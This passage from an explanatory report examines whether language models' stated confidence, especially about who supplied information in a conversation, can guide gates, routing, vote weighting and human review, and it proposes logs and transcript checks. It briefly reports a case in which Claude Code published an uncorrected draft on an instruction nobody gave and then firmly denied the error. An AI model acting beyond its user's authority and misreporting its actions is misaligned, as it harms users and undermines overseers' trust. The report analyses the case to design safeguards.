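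The difference was clear in Qwen3.5-9B. After training on medical questions, its predictions on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. After training on arithmetic, where the new questions closely resembled the old ones, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Consistency is still useful because a competent model is usually right when it strongly favours an answer, but it doesn't help identify the cases where the strongly favoured answer is wrong.

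That weakness would matter for source memory. In nearly every session without feedback, the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B labelled all of its own words "external". If it gave that answer a high probability each time, a consistency-based score would have been high for all of those errors.

#### A failed attempt and its repair

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, and preregistered the experiment by publishing the plan and the criteria for success in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of right answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to write its most common answer followed by the target.

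To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had confidence targets close to 95%, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. The type 2 AUC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, so the attempt failed by the criteria set in advance.

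Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change that wasn't in the plan. The AUC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. The trained model almost always wrote either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95% and 22% of those it marked 5%, so the rating is useful for sorting answers but poor as a probability. Its accuracy was again about 50%. On exam questions, which were not in the training data, the AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. The experiment needs repeating because Cacioli found the remedy after seeing the first result and tested it on one small model with one training run.

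#### Better confidence in words

The best evidence that training can improve stated confidence comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They rewarded a model for its answer and its confidence together. If the model states confidence p, it receives 2p − p² when the answer is right and −p² when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

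q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then q², so the model also gains by being right more often.

On factual questions, training lowered the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model gave 89% of its wrong answers a confidence above 0.7 before training, and 4% afterwards. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 36% for every answer would have scored 0.23, so the trained ratings separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

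Guo and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after training. The overall structure changed little, but high and low confidence became more clearly separated in the last layers. They conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. This supports the view that confidence ratings on factual questions are poor partly because models fail to express what they represent internally, and this evidence relies less on angles between probes.

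In a separate experiment, they trained a model to write a warning marker during its reasoning when it was unsure of a fact. These markers, combined with a probe that decided which warnings to act on, flagged 88% of wrong answers, up from 15%. A similar marker could record that a model had assumed the shop owner's figure of 340. It would have to appear in the visible reply, because software often deletes the reasoning before the next message.

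### Untested on delayed source questions

These training and steering experiments all used factual, mathematical or exam questions, and none used source questions, either immediate or delayed. There is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to source questions, given the small improvement on exam questions in Cacioli's experiment and the shift from accuracy to consistency that Yax and colleagues found on unfamiliar topics.

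The word-pair experiment would be a good place to start, since its models are open and anyone can read their activations. After a delay, the answer is still in the text as long as the session fits in the context window, but the information may not reach the activations from which the model writes its source judgment. Researchers could train a probe to predict the true source from those activations, then test it on new word pairs and sessions. If the probe succeeded in one of the Gemma models with a d' near zero, the model would have had the information without using it. If it failed, the information would probably be absent from those activations, although a simple probe can miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

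Llama 3.3 needs a different test because its answers already show that it had evidence about the source. Researchers could use a probe to predict whether each source judgment was right, then compare the probe's type 2 AUC with that of the stated ratings. They should make this comparison separately for "internal" and "external" answers, so that the probe can't score well just by detecting which answer the model gave.

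Training data for such a test would be easy to make, since the software records who supplied every word. The data would have to include many wrong judgments with low confidence targets, or the training could fail in the same way as Cacioli's first attempt. The trained model would also need testing on longer delays than those in the training data, because it could learn how often it is wrong after 20 pairs without learning which of its answers are wrong.

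## What happens when systems and people act on stated confidence

A confidence rating matters when a program or a person acts differently because of it. Servajean and Servajean distinguish three arrangements, in which an AI system acts alone, decides jointly with people, or gives advice that a person is free to ignore. A system that acts alone only has to estimate its uncertainty, but when people are involved, it also has to communicate it to them.

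### Four uses of a rating

Suppose the shop owner's assistant answers that the owner supplied the figure of 340, and rates its confidence at 95%. The simplest way to use that rating is to have software compare it with a threshold the operator chose in advance. If the rating is high enough, the software accepts the attribution. Otherwise it sends the question to a larger model or a human reviewer.

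The best threshold depends on what errors and checks cost. Let p be the chance that the attribution is right, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and C the cost of a check that always finds the true source. Accepting without a check loses (1 − p)L on average, so a check is worth its cost when

p < 1 − C/L

If a review costs $1 and a wrong attribution costs $20, it is worth reviewing any attribution with a stated confidence below 95%. This calculation only works if stated confidence matches how often the attributions are correct. If it doesn't, the operator has to find a threshold by testing different values on attributions whose sources are known.

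Software can also respond to a low rating by searching for relevant evidence, adding it to the context window and asking the question again. For a source question, the evidence is usually an earlier message, and searching a saved conversation is cheap. If a search costs a tenth of a cent and a wrong attribution costs $5, then under the formula, skipping the search is justified only when a rating reliably indicates a chance of being right above 99.98%.

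When several agents answer the same question, software can use their confidence ratings to weight their votes. When a person receives a rating as advice, it affects whether they check the answer. Each person has their own threshold for checking, which isn't available to the software.

### A gate over 1,000 attributions

Suppose two models each make 1,000 source attributions, and a gate accepts those with high ratings. Model A is right on 750. The gate passes 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Model B is right on 900, but the gate passes only 50% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. (The figures are invented.)

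| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the gate | 750 | 900 |
| Accepted: right | 600 | 450 |
| Accepted: wrong | 75 | 70 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 88.9% | 86.5% |
| Sent to review: right | 150 | 450 |
| Sent to review: wrong | 175 | 30 |
| Share of reviewed answers that are right | 46.2% | 93.8% |

Model B is the better model, but what the gate accepts from it is slightly worse. The odds of being right explain why:

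odds after the gate = odds before the gate × (share of right answers passed / share of wrong answers passed)

The gate passes 3 × 80/30 = 8 right answers for each wrong one from Model A, and 9 × 50/70 ≈ 6.4 from Model B. Accepting everything from Model B would have given nine right answers for each wrong one, or 90% accuracy. A gate improves on accepting everything only if it passes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

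Reviewers find errors in 54% of Model A's rejected answers but only 6% of Model B's, because Model B's rejected answers are more often correct than the ones the gate accepts. If reviewers never make mistakes, 75 of Model A's errors remain after 325 reviews, and 70 of Model B's remain after 480. Reviewing 480 of Model B's answers at random would have caught 48 errors on average, compared with 30 when the gate selects them.

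An operator who replaced Model A with Model B and kept the gate might not notice the problem, because overall accuracy would have risen from 75% to 90% and the reviewers would report that nearly every answer they saw was correct. Only an audit of the accepted answers would reveal it.

Reversing the gate so that reviewers check the confident answers would catch 70 of Model B's 100 errors, but it is risky because the ratings might not stay reversed. The nearest real case is Llama 3.3, whose below-chance ratings come from short sessions with feedback.

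### Routing between models

Routing is the most common use of a gate in research on language models. In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and a larger one takes over if that answer looks doubtful. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes some systems that also hold back questions that seem unsolvable from the larger model, since sending them there would waste money.

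A cascade is meant to save money. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 20, and the cascade escalates a fifth of the questions. The average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, 75% less than sending every question to the large model. But *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade runs the small model on every question, and runs it several times if it estimates confidence from repeated answers. With five answers per question, the average cost in this example rises to 9 units. Stated confidence is attractive partly because it needs only one answer.

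Routing decisions by stated confidence can work. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested a cascade for scoring educational assessments, in which a small model passed a decision to a large one when its stated confidence was low. With Claude models, the cascade cost 76% less than using the large model every time, and the median wait was 61% shorter. With Gemini models, the cascade agreed less well with the reference scores than the large model alone did. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.026 lower (confidence interval 0.010 to 0.042). The paper attributes this to the small Gemini model's poor calibration, but its explanation, that the routing signal was uninformative, describes a lack of sensitivity. Recalibrating the ratings wouldn't have changed which answers ranked lowest.

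These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because each threshold was chosen on the same data used to measure performance. The paper acknowledges that a real deployment would need separate data for choosing thresholds.

Token probabilities can fail as a routing signal too. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured token entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. In three of the four model families tested, the entropy was below 0.001 bits, so a router could not usefully separate the answers with any threshold, just as it could not if a model always wrote "95%".

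Other results are more encouraging. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which simple confidence measures were competitive with trained routers.

It is hard to tell how much of this success would carry over to source questions. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* reports that earlier cascade studies compared confidence with random escalation and with trained routers, but it identifies none that tested how well the question text alone would have predicted errors. A small model might route well just by giving low ratings to questions that look hard. Source questions all look much the same, and the difficulty of one like "Who gave the figure of 340?" depends on what happened sixty messages earlier. A router that relies on how the question looks would therefore have little basis for predicting errors.

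### Abstaining and retrieving

If there is no larger model to call, a system can decline to answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that replies "I don't know" when key patient information is missing, so that the case goes to a clinician.

If a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers only moderately well, abstaining when confidence is low also withholds many right answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with well-calibrated confidence is wrong 25% of the time. To get its error rate down to 5%, it has to withhold more than half of its right answers.

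The odds formula shows why the gate has to withhold so many right answers. Going from 75% right to 95% right raises the odds from 3 to 19, so the gate has to pass right answers at more than six times the rate of wrong ones. The same paper cites an average AUC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a gate using a signal with that AUC would have to withhold about 70% of the right answers to reach the 5% error target. A model that abstained this often on source questions would be little use to the shop owner, who could find the answer faster by scrolling up.

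Retrieval wastes less, since an unnecessary search takes time but doesn't lose a right answer. Guo and colleagues used their trained uncertainty marker to trigger retrieval. After training, about 83% of the system's searches involved wrong answers, up from 54% before. It searched far more often, but the number of needless searches hardly changed (about 111 before training and 116 after, calculated from the published figures).

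The reward for this training contains a threshold. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. If q is the chance of being right, using the marker earns 3.5q on average and leaving it out earns 5q − 2(1 − q). Using the marker therefore earns more when q is below about 0.57, assuming that writing it doesn't change the answer. An operator for whom errors do more harm than this reward assumes would want more markers, and would have to change the reward and train the model again. With a stated percentage, the operator can move the threshold at any time.

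### Weighting votes

Suppose three agents have to say who supplied the 340. Two say it was the assistant, each with 60% confidence, and the third says it was the owner, with 95% confidence. If the agents are independent and their confidence is calibrated, each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of its odds. The two votes for the assistant have odds of 1.5 each, and the vote for the owner has odds of 19. The combined odds in favour of the owner are

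19 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 8.4

so the single confident agent outvotes the other two, with an 89% chance of being right. If that agent is really right only 60% of the time when it says 95%, the correct odds are 1.5 / 2.25 = 0.67, and the chance that the owner supplied the figure is 40%. A simple majority vote would have given the better answer.

When agents' votes are weighted by their stated confidence, differences in how they use the confidence scale distort the result more than overconfidence they all share. In the word-pair experiment, such a vote would have favoured the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B over the more accurate Llama 3.3. Weighting each agent by its measured accuracy on source questions would avoid this. Ranjan and colleagues had each model judge only its own session, so their results can't show how well a group would judge the same transcript.

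The best case for weighting by confidence comes from research on people. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people had to agree on which of two displays contained an odd patch. The pairs' decisions fitted a model in which both people communicate their confidence and the more confident one carries more weight. Two people of similar ability did better together than alone, but combining judgments did harm when one person was much better than the other. In a later study, pairs whose confidence was more informative gained more from working together.

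These conditions can fail when agents vote on a source, because the agents may differ greatly in ability, as the word-pair models did, and are often not independent. If all three read a summary that wrongly lists the 340 among the facts the owner supplied, their agreement comes from that one error, and adding more agents would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### People who read the model's answers

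Many users never see a numerical confidence score, so they judge the assistant's confidence from how its reply sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works in a study of 301 people. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

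The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed hardly any of that information.

In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants responded strongly to the wording. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that backs up a wrong attribution with a detailed account of the earlier conversation could be more persuasive for the same reason.

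Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the token probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is evidence that an honest "I'm not sure" helps, though it comes from sorting existing results, not from a new experiment with matched wording. The benefit also depends heavily on the signal behind the wording, since people would presumably respond just as strongly to wording based on Model B's ratings.

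Knowing which answers to doubt didn't help participants answer more questions correctly, because most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced were right 39% of the time. Source questions may be different, because a user who doubts the model can often check the transcript.

#### A less accurate adviser that helped more

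Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the value of sensitivity directly. In their experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence rating and could change their own answer. The AI was simulated, so the experimenters could set its accuracy and AUC separately.

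Their theory describes an ideal person who follows the AI only when its rating implies a better chance of being right than their own judgment has. If the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the accuracy of the final answer is

p × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

Φ gives the proportion of the standard bell curve that lies below a point, d is √2 × z(AUC), and r is (log-odds of p − log-odds of a)/d − d/2. The person overrides a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones. The last column of the table applies the formula to someone who is right 55% of the time without help, the average for the participants.

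| AI accuracy | AI's type 2 AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The adviser in the last row was less accurate than the others, but it helped people more than the first three did because they could tell when to follow it. Sensitivity can also make a team more accurate than either member. The fourth adviser was right 66% of the time and the people 53%, but together they were right 78% of the time.

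Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about ordinary use. First, an AUC of 0.99 is higher than users can count on from a language model's stated confidence. In the immediate word-pair tests, the AUC for external items ranged from 0.49 to about 0.97, depending on the model and the format. Second, participants learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out how reliable a rating of 80 was. The shop owner rarely learns whether an attribution was right, so she can't adjust in the same way. Li and Steyvers also didn't test an adviser with an AUC below 0.5. An ideal person would learn to distrust that adviser's high ratings, but someone without feedback would probably keep trusting them.

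*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* used seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy, calibration and sensitivity. People adapted to the advice but didn't make the best use of it, even though they too received feedback.

#### Effort and assumed confidence

In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. Overall, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. The best policy in this setting was to use the AI's answer when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction.

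That is good advice for a system like Model A, but with one like Model B it would automate the less reliable answers. Human review wouldn't make up for this if people check less carefully when the rating is high, since most of Model B's errors are in its highly rated answers.

People may assume a system is highly confident even when it hasn't expressed any confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports an illusion of confidence in AI systems, which depends partly on how accurate people think the system is and how fast it responds. Language models' replies seldom correct this impression. Steyvers and Peters say the models tend not to express uncertainty, possibly because training rewards replies that people prefer, and people prefer replies without hedges.

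Telling users how accurate the system is overall may prevent the illusion. Lee and colleagues, including Odegaard of the word-pair experiment, argue that an AI should also report its long-run metacognitive sensitivity, so that users know how much to rely on its confidence ratings. Their perspective paper draws on research with people and doesn't test the proposal. For source questions, a single figure could mislead, since Gemma 3 12B's gamma changed sign between two formats of the same test. A useful figure would have to be measured in conversations like the user's own.

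### What the documented cases record

In Dwyer's case, described earlier, the error had a consequence outside the conversation because Claude Code published the uncorrected draft. The account doesn't include a confidence rating, and Claude Code made its firm denial only after publishing. The published account of the model that credited a paper by Mian and Sufi to other economists doesn't include a rating either, so neither case can show whether a confidence gate would have stopped the error.

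Dwyer's case shows a weakness in using a gate. Nobody asked Claude Code where the instruction came from before it acted, so a gate would have had no attribution to accept or reject. The source error was implicit in the action. To prevent such an error, the software would have to ask which message authorised an action before any step that is hard to undo, and check that the message came from the user.

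Readers could learn much more from an incident report if it included the exact text the model received, any rating the model gave, the threshold in use and what the software did next.

### Remedies and what each one fixes

Ranjan and colleagues warn against treating a model's stated confidence as a calibrated probability in high-stakes settings without independent validation. They also recommend testing models' source memory before using them in long conversations or agentic work. These are two of four main remedies, which address different failures.

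| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A log of sources kept outside the model | Lost records, including those that a summary drops | Claims that change form, and wrong entries |
| A check against the transcript | Errors about messages still on file | Missing or mislabelled messages |
| A threshold validated on long conversations | A gate that passes too many wrong answers | Confident errors above the threshold |
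| A source-memory test before release | The choice of an unsuitable model | The remaining errors of the chosen model |

#### Logs and transcripts

A log records each item when it enters the conversation. When the assistant first assumes 340 orders, the software stores the number, the message it appeared in, and the model as its source. The entry remains after the software shortens the conversation. The software has to take the source from the component that produced the text, because a role marker may be wrong.

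Information is hard to trace when it changes form. If the assistant multiplies 340 by the owner's price, the result comes from both the assistant and the owner. A log can record such a calculation if a program performs it, but the log may not show where an idea came from after the model has rephrased it over several messages. Watermarking, another external method that Ranjan and colleagues mention, hides a statistical pattern in generated text, but it needs more text than a bare number.

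If there is no log, the saved transcript can serve much of the same purpose. Software can require the model to name the message that supplied the 340 and quote it, then check that the quotation appears in a message from the owner. If it doesn't, the software rejects the attribution, regardless of the confidence rating. In the word-pair experiment, a simple search of the experimenters' messages would have answered nearly every question. The search must cover the full transcript, not the shortened version in the model's context window.

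A similar comparison would catch copying failures, and for exact words and numbers it takes a few lines of code. In the immediate tests, the models were less confident after miscopying a word, but in the delayed test they were not. Ranjan and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring copying accuracy as a separate safety metric.

#### Thresholds and tests

An operator using a confidence gate needs to validate it on conversations as long as the real ones. *RouteNLP* (2026) shows what validation can involve, although it uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence. It sets a separate threshold for each task and each model in its cascade, using 500 examples each time. The thresholds are meant to ensure that at most 5% of all answers are both inadequate and accepted. The measured rate was 4.2%, though the paper notes that the true rate could be as high as 6.6%. It also states that its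 guarantee fails if new questions differ from the examples. A threshold set on ten-message conversations could therefore fail after sixty messages.

Another problem with the published formula is that it doesn't limit how many bad answers pass. It sets the threshold so that about 95% of good answers do. If confidence carried no information and half of the answers were bad, about 95% of the bad ones would pass too, so nearly half of all answers would be bad ones that passed. The measured error rate is therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

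For a source gate, the number of errors in the validation data matters more than the total number of attributions. If a model like Model B makes 500 attributions and gets 90% right, only 50 are wrong. The estimated pass rate would be about 20 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That is precise enough to show that the gate works backwards, but not to set a fine threshold.

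A source-memory test before release can use the same data. The test should report accuracy and the gate's pass rates separately for "the user said it" and "I said it", because average accuracy can hide a preference for one answer. It should report these results at several conversation lengths, with and without corrections during the conversation. This would have exposed both the models with a d' near zero and Gemma 3 12B's reversed answers. The operator could then choose another model or avoid asking this one about sources.

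### Keeping confidence as one signal

The ratings can still be useful to software. They are informative in some short tasks, training can improve them, and collecting them takes almost no effort. Some questions about sources are also hard to check, because the transcript is gone or because the user is asking about an idea that both sides developed over many messages. In those cases, a rating is better than nothing if someone has shown that the model's answers are right somewhat more often when the rating is high.

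A low rating is also safer to act on than a high one. A misleading rating just wastes some effort if software uses low ratings only to add checks, but it lets errors through if software uses high ratings to skip them. For the shop owner's 340, the assistant's 95% shouldn't replace a search of the transcript, but a rating of 50% could be a good reason to ask the owner to confirm the number before ordering vans.

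If an operator skips checks on confident answers, a random audit can show whether the practice still works. Suppose the software sends one in twenty accepted attributions to a reviewer without showing the rating. For Model B, this would add 26 reviews for every 1,000 attributions, and three or four of those reviews would find an error. The ordinary reviews of rejected answers find an error in only one in sixteen. After a few thousand attributions, the operator would see that the answers the gate accepts are wrong more often than the ones it rejects, and could switch the gate off.
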